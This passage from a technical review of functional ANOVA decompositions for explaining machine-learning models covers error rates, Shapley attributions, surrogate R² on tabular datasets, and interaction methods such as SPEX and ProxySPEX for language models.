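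The comparison also does not control for the number of queries. With eight inputs, A2D2E uses 256 queries per data point to estimate all the main effects, whereas accumulated local effects use 16. For the eight-input formula, A2D2E's error is only 4% to 10% lower. Chang and Chang do not test accumulated local effects with the same number of queries.

In another experiment, Chang and Chang query the formula directly, without training a model. The formula equals x1x2 + x1x3 when x1 and x2 differ by less than 1.2 and changes steeply outside that band. Most of the 1,000 data points lie inside the band. The table gives the error for different numbers of intervals.

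| Intervals | Accumulated local effects | A2D2E |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.97 | 3.14 |
| 5 | 10.03 | 1.60 |
| 10 | 4.64 | 3.08 |
| 40 | 5.00 | 4.99 |

With few intervals, accumulated local effects move points a long way, often into the steep region. A2D2E avoids this by querying only a small cube around each point. At 40 intervals, the number used in the other experiments, the two methods perform almost equally well. DALE, which averages exact derivatives at the data points, gives errors within 0.02 of A2D2E's for every number of intervals tested, so querying the extra corners brings almost no benefit when the answers are exact.

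A2D2E's error is smallest at five intervals and rises with more, although the proven discretization error falls as the intervals narrow. Sampling noise probably causes the rise. Inside the band, the slope in x1 is x2 + x3, and x3 has a standard deviation of 20. Narrower intervals contain fewer points, so their average slopes are less accurate. The experiment therefore doesn't test the proven rate.

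**Formulas with interactions.** When inputs are correlated and also interact, the methods estimate different main effects, so no single curve is correct for all of them. Chang and Chang nevertheless compare the methods' estimates on three such formulas with the main effects for independent inputs, and acknowledge that this is unfair. For x1x2 − x2x3 + x1x4 with highly dependent inputs, the error is 0.802 for partial dependence, 0.175 for accumulated local effects and 0.172 for A2D2E. Partial dependence estimates nearly the same main effects as the reference, so most of its error must come from the model's outputs far from the data.

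Ferrere and colleagues avoid the problem of competing targets by deriving the correct components for dependent inputs. Their test function has three correlated inputs. It contains main effects for inputs 1 and 2 and an interaction between them, but does not depend on input 3. They train a neural network and a boosted-tree model on it and plot the estimated main effects beside the true ones. The curves for inputs 1 and 2 follow the true ones closely. The curve for input 3 stays near zero, which is a useful check because input 3 is correlated with the other two. But the comparison is by eye and covers only main effects, so it does not measure how accurately the method recovers the interaction.

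### Measuring the error against the number of queries

To test the error rates directly, we would estimate a known component with increasing numbers of queries and plot the error on logarithmic axes. If the components have exactly three derivatives, the slope should be −3 for an input without interactions and −3/2 for a pair.

The cubic rule from the estimator would not produce these slopes on the three functions of Tyagi and colleagues. It recovers the quadratic function exactly, so the error would be zero apart from rounding. The sine and cosine functions have derivatives of every order, so the slopes would be −4 and −2.

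A suitable main effect is |x|³ − 1/4, whose second derivative has a kink at zero. With an odd number of evenly spaced points, we can work out the error by hand. If the spacing is h, the cubic rule's weights of 4/36 and −1/36 for the answers one and two steps away give a fitted value at zero of

(2·4·h³ − 2·8h³)/36 = −(2/9)h³

instead of zero, and this is the largest error on the line. Centring changes it by less than 1%. For the pure interaction (|x_j|³ − 1/4)x_k, the largest error is also (2/9)h³, but a grid with the same spacing takes the square of the number of queries.

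| Queries on the line | Queries on the plane | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 121 | 0.0018 |
| 21 | 441 | 0.00022 |
| 41 | 1,681 | 0.000028 |
| 81 | 6,561 | 0.0000035 |

Halving the spacing divides the error by eight each time, and takes about twice as many queries on the line and four times as many on the plane. These results agree with both rates.

Fourier methods allow a similar test with randomly placed queries. Bartel and Schröter prove that the squared error of their fit equals the squared errors of the fitted components plus the variances of the components left out. We can therefore score each component separately and add the results. Their theory predicts that each component's error falls as a power of the number of frequencies, with the same exponents as for the grids with unequal smoothness described earlier.

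The slope against the number of queries should be slightly shallower, because the guarantee for random points requires the number of queries to grow slightly faster than the number of frequencies. About 100,000 queries are enough for 1,000 frequencies with 90% probability. The improvements described earlier were measured with the number of answers fixed at 100,000, so they show the value of choosing frequencies well but not the slope.

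We can use the same result to design a test that violates the assumptions. Suppose we add 0.1x1x2x3 to a function made of main effects and pairwise interactions, but still fit only those. The extra term has a standard deviation of 0.019, so the root-mean-square error cannot fall below 0.019, however many queries we make. On the plot, the line follows the predicted slope at first and then flattens.

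## What decompositions of trained models have shown

An analyst can compare the sum of the estimated components with a trained model's outputs, but can't check the estimates against the true components, which nobody knows in advance. Main effects and pairwise interactions together reproduce nearly all of a model's output on some datasets, but on others main effects alone reproduce almost none of it.

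### Reading the components

The analyst can plot the main effects as curves and the pairwise interactions as heat maps, and use their variance shares to see which matter most.

Herbinger and colleagues studied a model that predicts hourly bike rentals from ten inputs, including the hour, the temperature and whether it is a working day. Like input 2 in the running example, the working-day input affects the prediction only through interactions. Rentals peak at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days, but a ranking by main effects would put the working-day input last.

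The R package *midr* (Asashiba, Kozuma and Iwasawa, 2025) draws these curves and maps and ranks the components by their average absolute size. When inputs are correlated, it can restrict a map to points that occur in the data, so that readers don't interpret colours in regions where the model had no training data.

In *Distill-and-Compare* (2018), Tan, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive surrogate to imitate a black-box risk score and a second additive model to predict the actual outcomes. Where the two models' curves for an input differ, the score treats that input differently from what the outcomes would suggest.

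### Dividing a prediction among the inputs

People affected by a model usually ask about a single prediction, such as why it rejected their loan application. A common answer gives each input a number so that the numbers add up to the difference between this prediction and the average prediction. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players, is a standard way to choose these numbers.

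Suppose we reveal the inputs one at a time, in random order, and average f over the inputs we haven't yet revealed. An input's Shapley value is the mean change in this average when we reveal that input, taken over all orders. After we reveal a set S, the average is P_S f, the sum of all components whose inputs lie in S. The component for a pair is therefore added when we reveal the second of its two inputs. Each input is second in half of the orders, so its Shapley value includes half of the component. Similarly, the Shapley value of each input in a three-input component includes a third of that component.

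If f has only main effects and pairwise interactions, the Shapley value of input i at a point x is

f_i(x_i) + ½ Σ_j f_ij(x_i, x_j).

The running example f(x) = x1² + x2x3 + (1 + x3)x4² equals 2 at the point (1, −1, 1, 1), and its overall mean is 2/3.

| Component | Value | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main effect of input 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 | | | |
| Main effect of input 3 | 1/3 | | | 1/3 | |
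| Main effect of input 4 | 2/3 | | | | 2/3 |
| Interaction of 2 and 3 | −1 | | −1/2 | −1/2 | |
| Interaction of 3 and 4 | 2/3 | | | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Total | 4/3 | 2/3 | −1/2 | 1/6 | 1 |

The attributions add up to 4/3, the difference between 2 and 2/3. Input 3 receives 1/6 even though changing x3 alone has no effect at this point, where f is 1 − x3 + 1 + x3 = 2 with the other inputs fixed. It gets credit because the Shapley value also counts the orders in which we reveal it before input 2 or input 4. The 1/6 comes from three larger components, 1/3, −1 and 2/3, which add up to zero. We can always compute the attributions from the components, but not the reverse.

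For independent inputs, these attributions equal SHAP values, which many analysts use to explain predictions. When an input is held at any fixed value, its interactions average to zero, so its main effect at that value is the average of its SHAP values. Ferrere and colleagues plotted both for models that predict income from census data, and the main effect of age follows the centre of the SHAP values. Interactions cause the scatter around such a curve.

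Ferrere and colleagues compared exact attributions for categorical inputs with those from KernelSHAP, a sampling approximation, on two datasets with independent inputs. The exact calculation took 0.5 seconds on one dataset and 54 seconds on the other. The two definitions coincide on these datasets, so any difference between the attributions must be estimation error. The attributions nearly agreed for most inputs, but for the worst combination of input and class the mean squared difference was 0.044, a typical gap of 0.21, which is large for a probability.

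A surrogate that misses part of the model leaves part of each prediction unattributed. Ferrere and colleagues divide this remainder equally among all inputs. The attributions then add up to the model's prediction, but an input that has no effect on the model's output receives the same share of the remainder as any other.

### How much of a tabular model low-order components capture

The usual measure of fit is

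R² = 1 − (mean squared gap between surrogate and model) / (variance of the model's output).

An R² of 1 means the surrogate reproduces the model at every point tested, and an R² of 0 means it does no better than always predicting the model's average output. In May 2026, Ferrere and colleagues reported R² for six datasets, using their basis for dependent inputs and keeping only main effects and pairwise interactions. An asterisk marks fits with main effects alone.

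| Dataset | Inputs | Boosted trees | Neural network | Explainable boosting machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike Sharing | 8 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| California Housing | 8 | 0.86 | 0.88* | 0.89 |
| Census Income | 14 | 0.91* | 0.94* | 0.90* |
| Electrical Grid | 12 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Pima Indian Diabetes | 8 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Superconductivity | 81 | 0.86* | 0.89* | 0.88* |

A fourth type of model, the neural additive model, had an R² between 0.94 and 1.00 on the three datasets with reported results. R² is therefore above 0.8 in every reported result for all four types of model.

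Only the boosted trees and the ordinary neural networks provide evidence of how much of a trained model's variance comes from main effects and pairwise interactions. The other two models serve as a check on the estimator. An explainable boosting machine is by design a sum of one- and two-input functions, and a neural additive model is a sum of one-input functions, so a perfect estimator would score 1 on both. On California Housing, the estimator misses 11% of the variance of an explainable boosting machine, even though that model has no higher-order interactions. Polynomials fit the jumps of a tree-based model poorly, which probably also explains much of the 14% missing for the boosted trees. The true low-order share may therefore be higher than the value in the table.

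The explainable boosting machine also scored within 0.04 of the best model on each of the six datasets, so higher-order interactions add little to prediction on these datasets, although a black box could still contain some.

The March 2026 study by Ferrere and colleagues included harder cases. The table gives R² for main effects alone.

| Dataset | Model | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | tree-based model | about 1 |
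| Binarized MNIST | neural network | 0.54 |
| Connect-4 | random forest | 0.45 |
| DOTA2 | deep neural network | 0.36 |
| Poker Hand | transformer | 0.003 |

The R² of 0.54 comes from a network that classifies handwritten digits from 784 black or white pixels. The output to explain is the probability that the image shows a 3. Adding interactions between nearby pixels raised R² to 0.77 with 2,500 terms in total and to 0.86 with 10,000.

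The result for Poker Hand follows from the rules of the game. A pair depends on whether two ranks match, and a flush on whether all five suits match, so no single card makes either. Using 5,000 terms, including interactions, Ferrere and colleagues found that the ranks matter about ten times as much as the suits, which fits the game. They divide the remainder equally among the inputs, which adds the same amount to each and so can't have produced this difference.

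Choi and colleagues compared how accurately black boxes and their functional ANOVA surrogates predicted the labels on five real datasets, averaging over ten random data splits.

| Dataset | Measure | Black box | Surrogate | Highest order allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing | squared error | 0.164 | 0.165 | 4 |
| Abalone | squared error | 0.432 | 0.427 | 4 |
| German credit | area under ROC curve | 0.787 | 0.778 | 2 |
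| Online news | area under ROC curve | 0.723 | 0.720 | 4 |
| Letter | area under ROC curve | 0.996 | 0.994 | 4 |

The surrogates predict almost as well as the black boxes, and slightly better on Abalone. But these scores compare predictions with the true labels, not with the black box's outputs, and two equally accurate models can disagree on many individual cases. Four of the five surrogates could also use interactions of up to four inputs, so the results don't show that pairwise interactions are enough.

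For California Housing, Choi and colleagues call their surrogate's importance ranking similar to the one from SHAP, and both put latitude, longitude and income in the top three. But the two disagree about average household occupancy. Under SHAP, its importance is 38% of the top input's. In the surrogate's ranking, it falls outside the top five, and even the fifth input has only 0.4% of the top input's importance. The two measures define importance differently, which may explain part of this gap, but the surrogate's nearly identical accuracy did not reveal it.

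Maximum interpretation decomposition, the method behind midr, approximates a model with the sum of main effects and pairwise interactions that has the smallest mean squared difference from it. Asashiba and colleagues report this difference as a share of the variance of the model's output, which they call the uninterpreted variation ratio and which equals 1 − R².

In their main example, they trained a small neural network on 2,000 simulated examples from a standard test formula with ten inputs, five of them irrelevant. The ratio was 0.0012 on the training data and 0.0053 on 2,000 new examples. Both are small, but the ratio on new examples is more than four times as large because the surrogate had partly fitted the particular points used to build it.

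Overfitting matters more for small datasets. The diabetes dataset has 768 rows and eight inputs, and a surrogate with main effects and pairwise interactions has 741 coefficients if it uses polynomials up to degree five in each input. Such a surrogate could reproduce almost any outputs on those rows. The analyst can prevent this by querying the model at new points, which requires no new labels.

Asashiba and colleagues also trained 50 networks on data with two nearly equal inputs. The networks agreed near the data but differed elsewhere. Their midr curves were almost the same, but their partial dependence curves, which also average over points far from the data, varied widely.

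### Language models and text with parts removed

For a language model, the analyst usually explains one text at a time. The inputs are the text's words, sentences or passages, and the analyst either keeps each one or replaces it with a mask. The output must be a single number, such as the score for a positive review or the probability of the model's original answer after masking.

Masking "never" in the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" turns a positive score into a negative one. A simplified score would be 1 if the text keeps both "never" and "fails" or neither, and −1 if it keeps only one. If s_i is 1 for a kept word and −1 for a masked one, this score is the product of the two words' signs, so both main effects are zero and the whole effect is an interaction.

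If each word is kept independently with probability one half, every functional ANOVA component is one coefficient multiplied by the signs of the words involved, so finding the decomposition means finding the large coefficients.

The earlier rates, n^(-3) and n^(-3/2), do not apply when each word is either kept or masked. They come from smoothness, which limits how much a function can change between neighbouring query points, and here there are no values between the two settings. Two exact queries give the whole slice for one word, and four give the slice for a pair.

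Decomposition is difficult because there are so many possible components. A text of 1,000 words has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. If the function had only main effects and pairs, 500,501 well-chosen exact queries would determine it completely, however irregular it was. With fewer queries, the analyst has to assume that only a few coefficients are large and that most of these involve few words.

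**SPEX.** The method of Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, handles texts with about 1,000 inputs under this assumption. It finds the large coefficients without testing each set of words:

- A random rule sorts all possible sets of words into 256 bins. Queries at 256 related masks give the sum of the coefficients in each bin.
- Most bins contain at most one large coefficient. To find out which words it belongs to, the analyst switches a fixed group of words between kept and masked in all the queries. The coefficient changes sign if its set contains an odd number of the switched words.
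- The groups come from an error-correcting code, so the pattern of sign changes identifies the set even if some signs are wrong.
- The analyst repeats this with three sorting rules. A coefficient found in one bin helps to separate coefficients that share a bin under another rule.

The number of queries is about 3 × 256 × 5 × log n for n inputs, which is about 20,000 for 100 inputs. Going from 100 to 1,000 inputs increases it by only half.

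Kang and colleagues tested the method with small language models on film reviews and two question-answering datasets. On 10,000 random masks per text, its R² was about 20% higher than that of methods that give each word a single number. In one question with 128 sentences of context, the most important third-order interaction was among exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer.

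GPT-4o mini incorrectly answered a modified trolley problem 92.1% of the time. In this version, the runaway trolley is heading away from five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. SPEX found a harmful fourth-order interaction among both occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle.

Most interactions SPEX finds involve fewer than five inputs, but Kang and colleagues set the error-correcting code to identify sets of up to about five, so the method could easily miss larger ones. The third- and fourth-order examples still show that main effects and pairwise interactions are not always enough for text.

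Twenty thousand queries per text is too many for a large model. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduced the number about tenfold by using another regularity, which is that removing one input from a large interaction usually leaves a set whose interaction is also large. They removed one input at a time from the largest interactions in 20 examples, and the smaller set was also among the largest more than 80% of the time.

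Boosted trees learn functions with this structure well because they can find a main effect first and then refine it. ProxySPEX queries the language model at random masks, fits boosted trees to the outputs, and calculates the trees' coefficients exactly. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the full set. With between 2n log₂ n and 8n log₂ n queries, the surrogates had an R² about 15% to 25% higher than surrogates with main effects alone. The main-effect surrogates stopped improving as queries increased, as we would expect if the rest of the output comes from interactions.

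Boosted trees struggle to find an interaction among several words when no smaller subset of those words has an effect. If the output were the product of three signs, splitting on any single word would not improve a tree's fit, so the trees would be no more likely to split first on the right words than on any others. Butler and colleagues confirm in simulations that boosted trees do poorly on such functions.

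They also applied the method inside a model, treating the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (units that move information between words) as inputs and switching them off in different combinations. Interactions accounted for a larger share of the variation in the model's accuracy on history questions in later layers than in earlier ones. Considering interactions when choosing which heads to remove preserved more accuracy than using main effects alone.

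A related approach uses AND interactions, which add to the output only when every word in a set is present, and OR interactions, which do so when at least one is present. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) cites a proof that these reproduce a model's output on all 2^n masked versions of an n-word text. Any function can be represented this way with enough terms, so the more useful result is how few are needed. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), the top 3% to 5% of interactions closely match the output on every masked version. Ten words have 1,024 subsets, and 3% of those is about 31.

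*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an explanation as faithful if it predicts what happens when the analyst changes the input, and if the changes are of a kind that the model encountered in training. A surrogate with a high R² on masked text meets the first condition for those masks but may fail the second, because masked queries are far from ordinary training data, which includes few texts with half their words missing.

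Random masks also give little information about texts close to the original. With 100 words, 96% of random masks keep between 40 and 60 of them, and the chance of keeping 90 or more is about 10^(-17). R² on random masks therefore hardly measures how well a decomposition predicts the effect of removing one or two words, which readers often want to know.

Kang and colleagues partly address this with a second test. They remove the few inputs that the surrogate ranks as most influential from the full text and measure how much the output changes. On long texts, removing the inputs chosen by SPEX changed the output more than removing those chosen by methods that don't model interactions.

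### What a high R² can miss

A high R² can make a decomposition look more accurate than it is, because R² is based on squared errors. The root-mean-square error is √(1 − R²) times the standard deviation of the model's output.

| R² | Typical error, as a share of the standard deviation |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10% |
| 0.95 | 22% |
| 0.85 | 39% |
| 0.54 | 68% |

Even at an R² of 0.85, a surrogate's prediction for one person can differ noticeably from the model's.

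The error can also be concentrated in a few cases. Suppose we add 1.5 to the running example whenever x1, x2 and x3 all exceed 0.8, which happens in one thousandth of the cube. The best possible sum of main effects and pairs still has an R² of about 0.995, but in that corner it is wrong by 1.09, almost twice the standard deviation of f. If f were a credit score, the surrogate would give everyone in that corner the wrong explanation despite its high R². A small sup-norm error would rule this out.

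The same arithmetic applies to groups of people. If a group makes up 5% of the data and the mean squared error within it is as large as the model's overall variance, the group's error lowers the overall R² by only 0.05.

### Opposite effects in subgroups

A main effect can also mislead when the decomposition is exact. Herbinger and colleagues use the model

3x1x2 + x3 + 2x4,

where x1 is centred at zero and x2 is −1 or 1 with equal probability. The main effect of input 1 is zero. Yet the output rises by 3 for each unit of x1 in one half of the population and falls by 3 in the other half. The complete decomposition contains this information in the interaction 3x1x2, but the main-effect curve for input 1 is flat.

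Pairs can hide subgroup differences in the same way. In another of their examples, the model is

- x1 + 0.7x1x2 when x3 is zero or more
- −x1 + 0.7x1x4 when x3 is negative.

The inputs are independent standard normal variables. Over the whole population, every main effect is zero and the pairwise interactions explain 84% of the variance. The remaining 16% is third-order, because x3 determines whether x1 interacts with x2 or with x4. Splitting the population at x3 = 0 removes the third-order part. Within each half, one main effect and one pairwise interaction describe the model exactly.

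GRANITE, a method by Herbinger and colleagues, searches for such splits automatically. In the bike-rental data, it first separates working days from other days. For three types of model, a single split reduced the disagreement between the average curves and the curves for individual cases to 26–30% of its original size. Three levels of splits, which create up to eight groups, reduced it to 3% or 4%. Splitting works best when an effect changes abruptly. If the effect changes gradually, the analyst needs many groups, which makes the explanation harder to read.

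Heiß and colleagues' method, SAILS, estimates the shape of each interaction when one feature's effect changes gradually with another. They applied it to a model of hourly electricity use in Tetouan, Morocco, and examined the effect of solar radiation. The model predicts extra demand when radiation and temperature are both low, which fits a need for lighting and heating, and when both are high, which fits air conditioning. An average curve for radiation would blend these two situations.

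The fitted functions explained 96% of the variation in the local slopes. Heiß and colleagues attribute the remaining 4% to possible higher-order interactions or to the jumps of the tree-based model. The 96% figure describes slopes on the training data, so we can't compare it directly with the R² values for model outputs.

### Measuring the remainder

One reply to these objections is that the analyst can measure what the surrogate misses. With query access, the analyst can calculate the residual, which is the model's output minus the surrogate's, at any point. The analyst can then report the largest residual found and the mean squared residual for each relevant group, as well as the uninterpreted variation ratio. For an explanation of one person's prediction, the most useful number is that person's residual, because it is the part of the prediction that the explanation leaves out.

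Checking random points can show that large errors are rare. If none of 3,000 fresh random points has a residual above some limit, the analyst can be 95% confident that fewer than one input in a thousand has a residual above that limit. But 1,000 random points would miss the corner in the modified example 37% of the time. The check also can't limit the size of the rare errors without an assumption such as a bound on derivatives, as in the earlier rates.

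Large residuals are more informative than a low R² alone because they also show where the decomposition fits poorly. If they cluster in one region, the analyst can split the data there or add a higher-order component.

Even when the residual is small, several decompositions can fit the same outputs equally well if the inputs depend strongly on each other. An accurate surrogate may also be too complicated to understand. Ten inputs already have 45 pairwise interaction maps, and the 10,000 terms for the digit classifier are too many to read one by one. Kang and colleagues and Butler and colleagues both list the difficulty of interpreting many interactions as a limitation of their methods.

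The surrogate also describes the model's outputs without showing how the model computes them. Two networks with the same outputs for every input have the same functional ANOVA, even if they calculate those outputs in completely different ways. Butler and colleagues present their method as a way to find which combinations of inputs matter, and leave how the model processes them to research on its internal mechanisms.
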